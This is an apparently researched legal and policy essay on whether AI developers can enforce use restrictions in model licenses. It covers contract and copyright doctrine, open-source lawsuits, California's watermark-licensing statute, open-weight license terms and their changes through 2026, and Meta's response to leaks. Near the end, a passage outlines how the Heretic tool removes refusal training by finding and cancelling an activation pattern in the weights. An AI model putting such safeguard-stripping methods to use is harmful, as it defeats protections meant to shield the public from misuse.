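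The student then uploads the weights to a mirror site without the license, and a friend downloads them there. The developer can sue the student for failing to pass on the terms. But under the rule of privity it cannot enforce them against the friend, who never saw the terms or clicked to accept them and so has no contract with the developer. The result might differ if the license had come with the file and the friend had read it, because a court could treat his use of the model as acceptance.

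A valid copyright in the weights would bind the friend even without a contract. Judge Callahan (2010), in *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment*, gives this as one reason software companies prefer copyright claims to contract claims.

The developer might also accuse the friend of interfering with the student's contract, if he knew about the license and persuaded her to break it. Blizzard made a similar claim against MDY, which sold a program that played *World of Warcraft* automatically, and the Ninth Circuit sent it to trial. MDY knew that its customers were breaking Blizzard's terms and advertised ways to avoid detection. Someone who merely finds a file on a mirror site has done nothing comparable.

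Finally, the friend uses the model to write a program that steals passwords and posts it on a forum, where a stranger copies it. The stranger hasn't agreed to any terms and has never had a copy of the weights, so even a copyright in the weights wouldn't help. Courts have sometimes enforced restrictions on a particular object or copy of a program against people who later acquired it. Henderson and Lemley see nothing similar for a model's outputs, which developers usually don't claim to own. Prosecutors can charge the stranger with stealing passwords whether or not there is a license.

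### Conditions and promises

If a developer does own a copyright, its remedies depend on whether the user broke a condition or a promise. A condition limits the permission, so a user who breaks it may be copying without permission, which is infringement. Breaking a promise (or covenant) leaves the permission in place, so the developer can sue only for breach of contract. Contract damages are generally limited to the loss the breach caused. Callahan notes that for infringement, a copyright owner can seek up to $150,000 per work without proving a loss, and can also ask for the seizure of infringing copies and for legal costs.

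The model-train case, *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, depended on this difference. The trial judge had treated the duties to credit the authors and describe changes as mere promises, and had refused an injunction because a breach of contract does not by itself imply irreparable harm. Judge Hochberg (2008) disagreed, because the license granted the right to copy and modify the code "provided that" the user did certain things, and under California law those words typically create a condition. Katzer had argued that Jacobsen had no economic interest to protect because he gave the code away. Hochberg answered that free software can bring its authors a reputation, a larger market and improvements from strangers. Stanford CIS (2008), a law school center that represented groups supporting Jacobsen, welcomed the decision for strengthening public licenses that spell out their conditions.

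Under the Blizzard decision, a developer probably cannot make every restriction enforceable through copyright just by writing "provided that" in front of it. When someone runs a program, the computer copies it into memory, and that copy needs the owner's permission. Blizzard could therefore argue that a player who ran a forbidden bot was making an unlicensed copy of the game. Callahan rejected the argument because it would let a software company turn any conduct it disliked into copyright infringement. She required the broken term to be connected to one of the rights that copyright grants.

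Her opinion uses an example from an earlier case. A publisher lets a reader make one copy of a book but forbids him to read the last ten pages. A reader who makes a hundred copies infringes the copyright. If he makes one copy and reads to the end, he has at most broken a contract, because copyright does not cover reading.

Running a model also copies its weights into memory, so the same reasoning would apply. A duty to include the license with every copy of the weights could be a condition, but the Ninth Circuit would probably treat a ban on writing malware as only a promise, even if the developer called it a condition in the license. A developer with a valid copyright could also end the license of a user it caught writing malware and sue over any copies the user made afterward, but it would first have to identify the user.

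### What the open-source suits show

Open-source software offers the best evidence that public licenses can be enforced in court. Its developers publish their code for anyone to use, often under the GNU General Public License (GPL). The GPL requires companies that distribute programs built on the code to share their own source code on the same terms.

Artifex, an American company, released Ghostscript, a program for handling PDF files, under the GPL and sold a commercial license to customers who did not want to share their code. Hancom, a South Korean company, built Ghostscript into its office software without paying or releasing its source code. Artifex sued for breach of contract in *Artifex v. Hancom*, and Hancom argued that it had never signed anything. In 2017 a federal judge in San Francisco let the contract claim go ahead, partly because using the software counts as acceptance under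 the GPL and Hancom had publicly stated that it used Ghostscript under that license. She later held that a jury could base damages on the price of the commercial license. The companies settled that year.

The Software Freedom Conservancy (SFC), a nonprofit that promotes open-source software, is testing whether somebody other than the copyright owner can enforce the GPL. It bought a Vizio television in 2018, found GPL software in it, and sued Vizio in 2021 after asking for the source code. Copyright holders had brought all the earlier American cases over this version of the GPL, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). SFC is suing as a customer whom the license was meant to benefit. It also argues that Vizio directly offered, through a menu on the television, to supply it with the code on request.

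The judge at first leaned toward SFC on the direct offer, according to the Software Freedom Conservancy's *Judge Issues Tentative Ruling in Favor of SFC*. But in February 2026 she decided that both arguments needed a trial, which the court had scheduled for August, according to Baker Botts' *When Consumers Enforce Open Source* (2026). In December 2025 she had ruled for Vizio on a narrower point, that this version of the GPL does not require a company to let customers install modified software on its devices.

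If SFC's argument about customers succeeds, it could suggest a way to enforce AI licenses when developers lack a motive to sue. A license might let people harmed by a model's misuse enforce its terms themselves. A 1999 English statute allows this if the contract expressly grants the right. But a company has little reason to grant it, since the same people might try to enforce the company's own obligations, and many standard contracts exclude such rights.

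These suits only partly support use restrictions on AI. Jacobsen and Artifex had undisputed copyrights, and all three plaintiffs sued identifiable companies with products on sale. The duties also concerned copying and sharing code, which copyright covers. A ban on writing malware with a model lacks most of these advantages.

### When copyright law displaces a contract

Contract law is state law, and the federal Copyright Act displaces, or "preempts," state-law rights equivalent to copyright. A user can therefore argue that the developer is trying to get by contract a copyright it never had. The argument can succeed even for material that has no copyright, because otherwise states could restrict facts and ideas that Congress chose to leave free.

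Most courts ask whether the contract claim requires an "extra element" that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim. They disagree about whether the user's agreement counts as such an element.

In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a company sold consumers a CD-ROM of telephone listings from thousands of directories, under a license that forbade commercial use. Matthew Zeidenberg bought a copy and sold access to the listings online. The Seventh Circuit assumed that copyright did not protect the listings but enforced the license anyway. Judge Frank Easterbrook reasoned that a contract is not equivalent to a copyright, because it binds only the people who made it, while a copyright binds everyone.

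The Second Circuit, which covers New York, reached the opposite result in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius runs a website where fans transcribe song lyrics. It accused Google of breaching the site's terms by showing the transcriptions in search results. Genius did not own the lyrics, and Google said it had paid the people who did. The court held that copyright law preempted the claim because Genius was in effect trying to control copying. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023.

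William Alsup, a trial judge in San Francisco, took a broader approach in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024). Bright Data had collected public posts from the social network X and sold them. Alsup asked whether enforcing X's terms would frustrate the purposes of copyright law, and found that it would. X's users had given it permission to show their posts, but no right to stop others from copying them. Its terms would also have prevented people from relying on fair use, the rule that allows some copying without permission. Alsup distinguished X's mass-market terms from a contract negotiated by two sophisticated parties. In November 2024 he let X pursue a revised claim that the scraping had made its servers fail.

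Henderson and Lemley group the Sixth Circuit with the Second and consider the Ninth uncertain. In *Best Carpet Values v. Google* (2024), the Ninth Circuit found preemption when website owners objected to the way Google displayed copies of their pages, but the owners were not suing for breach of contract. Even the open-source cases conflict. After *Jacobsen* returned to the trial court, the judge dismissed the contract claim as preempted, while the judge in *Artifex*, in the same federal district, held that the duty to share source code was an extra element that avoided preemption. The uncertainty matters because a substantial majority of the terms that Newman and Sawicki studied require users to bring disputes in the provider's home jurisdiction. For many AI companies that is California, which is in the Ninth Circuit.

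### Bans on misuse and bans on competition

Henderson and Lemley conclude that courts are likely to give AI companies much less control than their terms provide for. They expect bans on building competing models to be the least likely to be enforced. A developer that sues over distillation resembles Genius, because it wants to control how others copy and build on outputs it doesn't claim to own. It would also be awkward for an AI company to defend its own training on other people's work as fair use while forbidding others to train on its outputs.

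Competition law also makes these bans harder to enforce. In *Lasercomb v. Reynolds* (1990), an appeals court refused to let a software company enforce its copyright because its standard license barred customers from developing competing software for 99 years. Henderson and Lemley note that California also voids most agreements not to compete. This may help a distiller less than it seems, because the state's supreme court held in *Ixchel v. Biogen* (2020) that judges should weigh the benefits and harms of such restrictions in contracts between businesses.

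Bans on dangerous uses have a better chance. Henderson and Lemley imagine a group that runs a disinformation campaign by pasting social media posts into ChatGPT and posting its replies. Every step involves copying, but OpenAI could argue that it objects to the deception and the harm to its business, which would give it the extra element. They expect specific terms that have little to do with copying to fare best. At the other extreme, Midjourney threatened in its old terms to collect money from users who infringed someone else's intellectual property, which comes close to enforcing copyright by contract.

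Even responsible-use terms could fail if more courts adopt Judge Alsup's reasoning, since a developer would be using mass-market terms to control material it does not own. But he also wrote that copyright law should not displace state privacy laws, which serve a different purpose from copyright. A ban on designing pathogens also serves a different purpose, so courts applying his reasoning would probably be more willing to enforce it than a ban on training competitors.

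Henderson and Lemley would still prefer legislatures to ban harmful uses directly. Companies write their terms without public oversight, and broad terms can deter useful work. The policy for Meta's Llama 3.2 model, for example, forbade users to circumvent its safety measures, with no exception for researchers testing them in good faith. Henderson and Lemley also expect companies to enforce bans on competition long before they enforce bans on misuse. And a company that persuades courts to enforce its terms may regret it, because many websites it wants to train on now have terms that forbid training.

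One objection is that Lemley and Henderson were too generous to developers. *Discussing Lemley and Henderson's "The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions"*, a post on the Indian law blog SpicyIP, largely agrees with them and argues that Indian courts could also refuse to enforce bans on competition on public policy grounds. A reader replied that even if a ban on misuse is valid, the developer would usually recover no damages for a breach, because the harm falls on someone else. This is a serious gap in Lemley and Henderson's argument, because they concentrate on whether terms are enforceable and say much less about what a developer would gain by enforcing them.

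A defender of the terms can reply that Easterbrook's reasoning suits a ban on misuse well, because the ban restrains only the person who accepted it and leaves everyone else free to use the same outputs. Terms can also influence people without a lawsuit. Newman and Sawicki cite research showing that contract terms made void by law may still deter people, and Henderson and Lemley accept that corporate users may comply to avoid a costly dispute. A bank will probably follow a license even if its enforceability is doubtful, but a ransomware gang is unlikely to.

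### What a court could award

Suppose a user breaks a model's terms by using it to write malware that shuts down a hospital. The hospital loses millions of dollars and patients may die. But the user's contract is with the developer, which may have lost only some staff time and perhaps a little of its reputation. A court would ordinarily compensate the developer only for its own loss.

Developers try to shift some of this risk with indemnity clauses, which require users to cover the company's costs if their conduct gets it sued. Newman and Sawicki found such clauses in virtually all the terms they examined. If the hospital sued the developer and won, the developer would have a large loss of its own to recover from the user, but it could recover only as much as the user could pay.

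A contract can also set the damages in advance. Under X's terms, anyone who collects more than a million posts in a day owes $15,000 per million. American courts enforce clauses like this if the amount is a reasonable estimate of a loss that would be hard to prove, but not if it is a penalty. X can support its figure with the price it charges for access to posts. An AI developer would struggle to estimate its own loss from a cyberattack someone carried out with its model, and a sum large enough to deter an attacker would look like a penalty.

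For safety, an order to stop is more useful than money. A court can order a party to do what it promised, and the Software Freedom Conservancy is seeking such an order against Vizio. It wants the source code and asks for no financial compensation. Baker Botts thinks the Conservancy may struggle to prove a financial loss, but expects that the court could still order Vizio to hand over the code. An AI developer could ask a judge to order a company to stop using a model for surveillance. The developer would have to show that money would not repair the harm, which should be easier when lives are at risk. The judge might still ask why harm to other people entitles the developer to an order.

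An injunction binds the defendant and people who knowingly help the defendant break it. A company with offices and bank accounts will usually obey, because a judge can fine it for contempt. An anonymous user in another country can ignore the order, and the developer may not know where to send it. Of the terms that Newman and Sawicki studied, 51 percent require arbitration. An arbitrator cannot punish anyone for contempt, so a developer would still need a court to enforce the decision.

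### The odds of a successful suit

The calculation below shows how quickly these obstacles add up. The numbers are illustrative guesses, and each one applies only if the developer has already got past the step above it.

| Step | Large American company | Anonymous criminal |
|---|---|---|
| The developer detects the breach | 50% | 10% |
| It identifies the user | 100% | 10% |
| A court has power over the user | 90% | 20% |
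| The developer wins | 40% | 40% |
| Chance of passing every step | 18% | 0.08% |

For the company, the chance is 0.5 × 1 × 0.9 × 0.4, or 18 percent. For the criminal, it is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.4, or one in 1,250. If the developer could win $5 million, each breach would cost the company an average of $900,000. The average for the criminal would be $4,000, assuming the criminal had the money to pay, and that would hardly deter someone who already risks prison for hacking.

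If the Supreme Court ruled that bans on misuse are fully enforceable, and this doubled the developer's chance of winning to 80 percent, the company's risk would rise to 36 percent, enough to change its behavior. The criminal's risk would rise only to one in 625. Checking customers' identities would help more against the criminal. If the developer could identify the criminal 80 percent of the time instead of 10, the criminal's risk would rise eightfold to about one in 156, even without any change in the law. Such checks are possible for a hosted model but almost impossible for weights that anyone can copy.

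### California's 96-hour rule

A statute can support a license term by giving the government power to enforce it. The *California AI Transparency Act* (SB 942, 2024) does this for license terms on the hidden markers that identify AI-generated content. The Act was due to take effect on January 1, 2026, but LexBlog reports that AB 853, signed in October 2025, delayed it until August 2, 2026. According to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*, it is now in force.

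The Act applies to providers whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users and are publicly accessible in California. They must put markers in the images, video and audio their systems produce, but need not mark text. Their licenses must forbid licensees from disabling the markers. A provider that learns a licensee has done so must revoke the license within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system.

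A provider that breaks these rules faces a civil penalty of $5,000 per violation, and, according to the National Law Review, each day counts as a separate violation. California's attorney general, city attorneys and county counsel can also ask a court to stop a licensee that keeps using a system after losing its license. They do not have to prove that the provider lost money. The licensee's duty to stop comes from the statute, so it does not depend on whether anyone can own model weights.

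Henderson and Lemley, who doubted that anyone would enforce the license term and saw little incentive to comply with it, were too pessimistic about companies that government lawyers can find and take to court. Their doubts are more justified for open-weight models, because a provider can hardly revoke the license of an anonymous downloader, and someone who got the weights from a mirror site may not be a licensee. The 96 hours also start only when the provider learns of the change, so a provider that never checks may never have to act.

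AB 853 partly closes this gap by regulating websites that offer model weights or source code for download. From January 1, 2027, these sites may not knowingly make available a generative AI system that fails to add the required markers. California can enforce this rule against a site such as Hugging Face even if the person who uploaded the model is anonymous and no one who downloads it has agreed to a license.

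## Use restrictions in open-weight licenses and the dispute over them

A developer that publishes a model's weights can put any conditions it likes in the license. Enforceable or not, a use restriction can improve safety only if it forbids something dangerous. Many restrictions in these licenses instead protect the developer's business, and the bans on dangerous uses vary a lot between licenses.

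### From BLOOM to Llama

AI developers borrowed the main permissive licenses, MIT and Apache, from open-source software. The RAIL initiative began in 2019 to promote an alternative, the Responsible AI License. The initiative defines this as a license that forbids certain uses and requires anyone who passes on the model, or a new model built from it, to impose at least the same bans. If a company fine-tunes a RAIL-licensed model to answer tax questions and publishes the result, the new model's license must include the original bans, even those that have nothing to do with tax.

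An OpenRAIL license is a Responsible AI License (RAIL) that is free of charge and lets people relicense their modified models on any terms that keep its list of forbidden uses. This makes it looser than the copyleft licenses used for some free software.

In 2022 the initiative helped write the license for BLOOM, a multilingual language model from BigScience, an international research collaboration. Anyone may use, change or sell BLOOM, except for about a dozen purposes. These include breaking the law, spreading false information to harm others, interpreting medical results and predicting whether someone will commit a crime. The license also treats a model distilled from BLOOM as a derivative, so the bans are meant to cover models trained to reproduce BLOOM's capabilities as well as copies of BLOOM itself.

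Stable Diffusion came out under a similar license later that year. Meta released its first Llama model in February 2023 for research only. In July it released Llama 2 under its own license, which allows commercial use but requires users to follow a separate acceptable use policy. Google released its Gemma models on similar terms, and the Chinese company DeepSeek adapted the BLOOM list.

In *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024) interviewed four developers who had chosen licenses with use restrictions. The developers wanted to share their work but worried about how people would use it. Some needed bans that existing licenses lacked. For example, a roboticist wanted to prohibit the destruction of people or property. But writing a license takes legal skill, which one interviewee described as "not our expertise". This helps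 explain why developers often copy a list of restrictions written for a different kind of model.

### What four licenses forbid

The table compares four licenses, ending with the one for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3*, a leading Chinese model released in July 2026.

| | BLOOM (2022) | DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | Llama 4 (2025) | Kimi K3 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlawful use | Banned | Banned | Banned | Banned |
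| Weapons | Not named | Only through the military ban | Bans developing illegal weapons and cites US laws on biological and chemical weapons | Not named |
| Cyberattacks | Not named | Not named | Bans creating malware | Not named |
| Military use | Not named | Banned "in any way" | Bans military and warfare uses | Not named |
| Surveillance | Bans uses in law enforcement, such as predicting crimes | Bans unauthorized use of personal data | Bans espionage and collecting private data without a legal right | Not named |
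| Passing on the terms | Bans must go into any later license or contract | Same as BLOOM | A copy of the license must go with the weights | The license text must go with every copy |

BLOOM's list reflects what worried researchers in 2022, mainly discrimination, disinformation and automated decisions about people. Llama 4's policy names the most dangerous uses. Kimi K3 is far more capable than BLOOM, but its license has no list of forbidden uses and only requires users to obey the law.

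A ban on unlawful use adds little, because someone who writes ransomware or builds a nerve agent already faces prison. A ban on military use can add more, because it can cover conduct that may otherwise be legal, such as an army using AI to choose targets. But the developer can waive such a ban, as Meta did in 2024 for American defense agencies and their contractors.

Developers who write their own licenses do not prioritize the gravest dangers either. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, studied 308 licenses created with a free online generator. The generator inserted ten bans automatically, including one on weaponry and warfare, and offered 15 more. Only 19 percent of the licenses added the ban on malware, and only 17 percent added the ban on building military weapons or helping nuclear proliferation. Bans on deceiving people and on defamation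 were somewhat more popular. The researchers suspect that users skipped the bans on physical harm because they thought a text generator was unlikely to cause it, not because they thought it unimportant. That was a reasonable view of most small models in 2024, but it is a poor guide to what a frontier model's license should forbid.

### Terms that protect the business

License terms can be sorted by whom a breach would hurt. Meta's Llama license covers both uses that harm third parties, such as making malware, and uses that harm Meta, such as a rival social network building Llama into its app. Companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 2 was released needed Meta's separate permission to use it. A start-up that passed that number later did not, so the term was aimed at a handful of companies that were already very large.

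Llama 2's license also forbade using the model or its outputs to improve any other large language model. In 2024, with Llama 3.1, Meta replaced this ban with a branding rule, which allows people to train other models on Llama's outputs if the new model's name begins with "Llama". The Chinese developer MiniMax has used a similar rule requiring names that start with "MiniMax". A branding rule doesn't directly improve safety, but it makes models built from the original easier to trace.

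Some licenses exclude whole regions. The Llama 4 license grants no rights to people who live in the European Union or companies based there, though they may use products that others have built with the model. Tencent has excluded the EU, Britain and South Korea from licenses for its Hunyuan models. Such terms mainly protect the developer from regulators, since people in the excluded regions are no more likely than others to misuse a model, and the file works equally well there.

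### How common use restrictions are

RAIL licenses spread quickly at first. McDuff and colleagues (2024) counted 209 model repositories using them on Hugging Face in September 2022, 4,035 in January 2023 and 41,700 in January 2024. By then RAIL licenses covered 24 percent of licensed repositories, a share second only to Apache's. Another 3,566 repositories used the Llama 2 license.

These numbers overstate how many developers favored use restrictions. Image generators were the most common type of model under RAIL licenses because many people had modified Stable Diffusion, whose license required them to keep the restrictions. RAIL models also ranked lower by downloads than by number of repositories.

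McDuff and colleagues' second study found that the share of models with use restrictions had halved by 2025. It covered 1.7 million models, of which almost 650,000 had a license. Of the licensed models, 12.1 percent had use restrictions and 61.5 percent had open-source licenses. The share with use restrictions fell even though the researchers now counted every license with such restrictions as a RAIL.

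In their January 2026 sample of 500 popular models, Chae and colleagues found that 17.8 percent had custom licenses with a use policy, like Llama's, and 61.4 percent had permissive licenses. Another 3.4 percent were Gemma models, which had a separate policy. This study covered only popular models and the other covered all models, so comparing them does not show a trend.

Chae and colleagues also found conflicting terms for Alibaba's Qwen models, which made up 19.2 percent of the 500. The models came with permissive licenses, mostly Apache, but Alibaba also published a usage policy on its website that restricts high-risk uses. The policy did not appear in the licenses or on the models' description pages. The Apache license grants broad rights to use and modify the work and lists every condition for redistributing it, so a ban announced elsewhere is not one of its terms. A user who downloaded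 Qwen under that license would probably never have heard of the policy and could reasonably ignore it.

### The dispute over the word "open"

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a nonprofit founded in 1998, maintains the most widely accepted definition of open-source software. Its sixth criterion rules out licenses that restrict anyone from using a program in a particular field, and gives business and genetic research as examples. A license that bans military use therefore doesn't meet the definition, and neither does one that bans commercial use.

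The rule has a practical purpose because a modern program may contain hundreds of components by different authors. If each author banned different uses, nobody could be sure what the whole program was allowed to do. The programmer Douglas Crockford released software under a license that required it to be used "for Good, not Evil". By his account, IBM's lawyers asked for an exemption because they could not promise that the company's customers would do no evil, and he granted it. Bans on particular uses can also make licenses incompatible. The GPL forbids adding restrictions, so a developer who builds on GPL code may be unable to release the result under an OpenRAIL license.

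OSI objected when Meta called Llama 2 open source in 2023, citing the license's limit on very large companies and its acceptable use policy. It later criticized the exclusion of Europeans too. In October 2024 it published an Open Source AI Definition, which requires that people be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission. The definition also requires developers to release the weights, the code for training and running the system, and detailed information about the training data. McDuff and colleagues (2025) describe the definition as partly a response to the spread of use restrictions. Few models meet it, because most developers who use permissive licenses still keep their training data and code private.

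The case for use restrictions comes largely from the people behind RAIL. Danish Contractor, Daniel McDuff and colleagues proposed in 2022 that developers use licenses to control how people use their models. McDuff and colleagues argued in 2024 that a researcher without a legal team otherwise has to choose between releasing a model with no conditions and not releasing it. Legislation takes years, while new models arrive every month. Developers also know their own models' weaknesses, and a general law is unlikely to set suitable limits for each model. For example, a translation system with a high error rate may be fine for tourists but dangerous in a hospital. Some public bodies have been persuaded, including PEReN, the French government's center of expertise on digital regulation, which prefers highly open models whose licenses do not allow unethical uses.

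OSI has the better claim to the term "open source", which meant freedom to use software for any purpose long before Llama was released. RAIL's supporters largely accept this by calling their own licenses "OpenRAIL" and distinguishing them from open-source ones. But failing to qualify as open source is no reason to reject a license for a dangerous model. OSI's concern about combining components is also weaker for a ban on biological weapons than for a ban on business use, because almost no combination of ordinary software would violate the weapons ban.

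It is harder to show that use restrictions work. McDuff and colleagues concede in their second study that tools for tracking whether people obey them are "severely lacking". Chae and colleagues list how such restrictions affect misuse among the open research questions.

### Vague terms and honest users

Kate Downing, a lawyer who advises companies on open-source software, objected in 2023 that these terms are vague and burden honest users. BLOOM's license, for example, forbids interpreting medical results, which might stop a clinic from using the model to explain in plain language what "benign" means. A 2026 MiniMax license, reproduced by ScanCode LicenseDB, forbids supporting "any military purpose", which might rule out payroll software for an army. Such terms will lead careful companies to ask a lawyer or choose another model, without deterring criminals, who won't read the license.

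Chae and colleagues respond to this kind of objection, though they don't name Downing. They argue that clear policies help honest users, because researchers and companies then know what they may do. They add that most people who build on open-weight models are technically capable, unlike the consumers who skip privacy notices, and that governments may impose stricter limits if developers don't set their own.

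McDuff and colleagues propose standardizing the terms. They compared 77 clauses from seven licenses and found that many overlapped, leaving 22 different restrictions. Some clauses contain sensible exceptions, such as allowing medical advice under a doctor's supervision. If the terms were standardized, a company's lawyers could learn one short list instead of studying every license. The IEEE, an engineering association, has since published a standard for these licenses.

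Standard wording saves reading time, but it doesn't make a vague ban clear. Chae and colleagues cite a stricter test from the researcher Kevin Klyman, under which private companies should restrict conduct only if the rule is clear, predictable and proportionate, and society broadly agrees that the conduct is wrong. A ban on helping someone build a biological weapon easily meets this test, while DeepSeek's ban on "inappropriate" content fails it.

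Downing's objection therefore applies much more to long lists of social harms than to a few bans on catastrophic uses, because almost no honest business would come close to violating those bans. Cyberattacks are the exception, because security firms write working exploits to test their clients' defenses, and a flat ban on malicious code could forbid that. A developer could instead ban attacks on systems without their owners' permission, a rule clear enough for security firms to follow.

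Her point about criminals is harder to answer. Chae and colleagues concede that enforcing licenses in court is difficult and propose other measures. A platform could make people acknowledge a model's risks before downloading it, let users report violations, and remove models repeatedly linked to misuse. These measures might work better than lawsuits, but a platform can take all of them without a use restriction in the license.

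### The European Union's exemption

The word "open" also has legal consequences in the European Union. The AI Act normally requires providers of general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on their models, but it exempts providers of free and open-source models from both duties. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* notes that these providers must still have a policy for respecting EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training content.

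To qualify, a license must allow people to access, use, modify and distribute the model. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a license does not qualify if it limits the model to research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, restricts use above a certain number of users, or requires a separate commercial license for particular uses. The guidelines appear to allow narrow, proportionate restrictions on uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. The guidelines do not bind courts, and the EU's Court of Justice could read the Act differently.

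On this reading, EU law is stricter about license terms that protect a developer's business than about those that protect people. Llama 4's license would fail to qualify because of its limit on very large companies, whether or not its ban on weapons was acceptable. Kimi K3's has no list of forbidden uses but would probably fail too, because it requires large hosting companies to sign a separate agreement. The Apache license with only a ban on biological weapons added would have a good chance of qualifying, even though OSI would not call it open source. BLOOM's longer list is harder to judge. Its ban on predicting crimes protects fundamental rights, but its ban on interpreting any medical result may be too broad to be proportionate.

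The exemption matters little for the most dangerous models, because it does not cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of these models have the full set of duties whatever their licenses forbid, so the exemption gives them no reason to add or omit safety terms.

### License changes in 2025 and 2026

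Until recently, Western companies wrote the restrictive licenses. *Latest open artifacts (#24)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) describes how this reversed. DeepSeek used a custom license for its V3 model but released R1 under the MIT license in January 2025, and many Chinese developers followed with MIT or Apache licenses. In 2026, Google and Meta switched to Apache, while the leading Chinese developers began adding conditions to their licenses.

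Competition probably explains much of this. In *7 posts tagged “janky-licenses”*, Willison (2026) suggested in April 2025 that Llama's license was becoming a liability because developers could choose equally good models with fewer conditions. By July 2026, Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) reports that Meta had spent a year mixing open and proprietary releases.

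In August Meta released an open-weight model called Muse Glimmer under the Apache license and said it would also publish a version of its Muse Spark 1.2 model (Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model*). Amanda Brock, who heads the industry group OpenUK, welcomed the "true open source licence" but pointed out that Meta had not released the training data or code (Saini (2026), in *Meta’s Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers*). Meta dropped the commercial limits that had annoyed developers, but it also dropped the bans on weapons, malware and military use. Meta and Google could both have kept a short list of banned uses and removed the other restrictions.

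The new Chinese terms are mostly about money. Moonshot's July 2025 license for Kimi K2 was the MIT license plus a requirement that very large commercial products display the model's name. The K3 license keeps that rule and adds another for companies that sell access to the model. If such a company and its affiliates earn more than $20 million in any 12 months, it needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Companies can still use K3 internally without paying. Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* describes the new rule as an attempt to recover training costs from cloud companies as Moonshot prepares to go public.

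Alibaba released the small Qwen3.8-27B under the Apache license and the largest version under custom terms, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*. Businesses that sell access to the large model, or build certain AI assistants on it, need a separate license once their annual revenue passes $50 million. The license for MiniMax's M3 also requires large companies to make an agreement, but unlike Kimi K3's license, it lists prohibited uses. Some Western developers still use restrictive terms too. The French company Mistral released its coding model Devstral 2 in December 2025 under terms that give no rights to companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue.

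These commercial terms could help safety indirectly, because a developer that must approve the large companies hosting its model learns who they are and could require them to check customers or block attacks. Moonshot's public license contains no such requirement, and adding one would not affect people who run the model on their own hardware.

Z.ai, another Chinese developer, released its earlier GLM models under the MIT license, but GLM-5.3 has its own license, which does include a security requirement. A company that sells access to the model and, with its affiliates, has annual revenue above $10 billion must pass Z.ai's security review before using the model commercially. Z.ai decides what the review covers. Brand and Lambert complain that the English text doesn't define "affiliates", which makes it hard for some companies to know whether the rule applies to them.

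If the aim is to prevent misuse, the threshold is in the wrong place. It covers companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, which already have security teams and reputations to protect, and exempts all small hosts and individuals. Z.ai did initially hold back GLM-5.3's weights because of the model's hacking abilities, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and published them on August 25, after a delay of about two weeks. noze's *GLM-5.3* reports that the model scored more than three times as high as its predecessor on a test of exploiting software flaws. Apart from the security review, GLM-5.3's license follows the MIT text almost word for word and does not specifically ban cyberattacks.

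## What happened when terms on released weights were broken

As of early December 2026, no court is publicly known to have issued a judgment enforcing a use restriction on downloadable model weights. McDuff and colleagues, who support such restrictions, acknowledged in 2025 that courts had not yet tested them. Developers who learned of a breach have sent legal notices, made statements to the press or done nothing. A city brought the best-known lawsuit over misuse of open-weight models, and it relied on public law instead of a license.

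### Meta's notices over leaked and altered models

In February 2023 Meta offered its first Llama models to researchers at universities, government agencies and nonprofits. It approved applicants case by case and required them to accept a license that barred commercial use. A week later someone posted a BitTorrent link to the complete weights on the anonymous message board 4chan, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. People who download a file through BitTorrent also pass pieces of it to others, so Meta had no central server to shut down. CyberScoop found that the weights were soon available through several torrents, and that someone had asked Meta on its own GitHub page to add a link to one.

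The leaker had presumably accepted the license or got the file from someone who had, but Meta has never publicly named anyone. The people who used the torrent had not agreed to any terms, so Meta claimed a property right, its only basis for acting against them.

On March 20 a contractor acting for Meta emailed GitHub a takedown notice about llama-dl, a repository that helped people download Llama's weights. Meta (2023) asserted that it owned the copyright or another exclusive right in Llama, and that most of the copies other users had made of the repository also infringed. GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories by the next day, and no judge considered whether Meta owned the right it claimed.

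The notice made the weights less convenient to find, but it did not affect the torrents. In June two US senators complained to Meta that the model was "available to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight" (Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023)). Meta is not known to have sued anyone over the leak, and in July it released Llama 2 for commercial use. Meta had learned of the breach within days because the leaker posted the link in public. It probably would not have noticed if someone had passed the file privately to a friend.

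Three years later Meta acted against Heretic, a free program that strips refusal training out of open-weight models, including Meta's. Such programs compare a model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, find the pattern that distinguishes the two, and edit the weights to cancel it. The newsletter LLM Daily (2026) reported in May that Heretic could do this to Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes on standard hardware. People had already used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which others had downloaded 13 million times.

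Meta's recent Llama policies forbid users to remove safety measures. According to Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*, a company representing Meta emailed the Heretic project a legal notice, and the project removed all its altered Llama models from the repositories it controlled. It is unclear which right or license term Meta relied on. The project also put a copy of its program on a German hosting site, planned more copies, and began developing ways to distribute models without depending on any one provider. Anyone can still download the program and alter Llama at home, and Meta has no claim over altered versions of other companies' models.

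### Llama and China's military

In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had built a military chatbot, ChatBIT, on Llama. The six researchers came from three institutions, two of them part of the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science. In a paper that June, they described fine-tuning a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama to gather intelligence and help with operational decisions. They did not say whether the army was using it.

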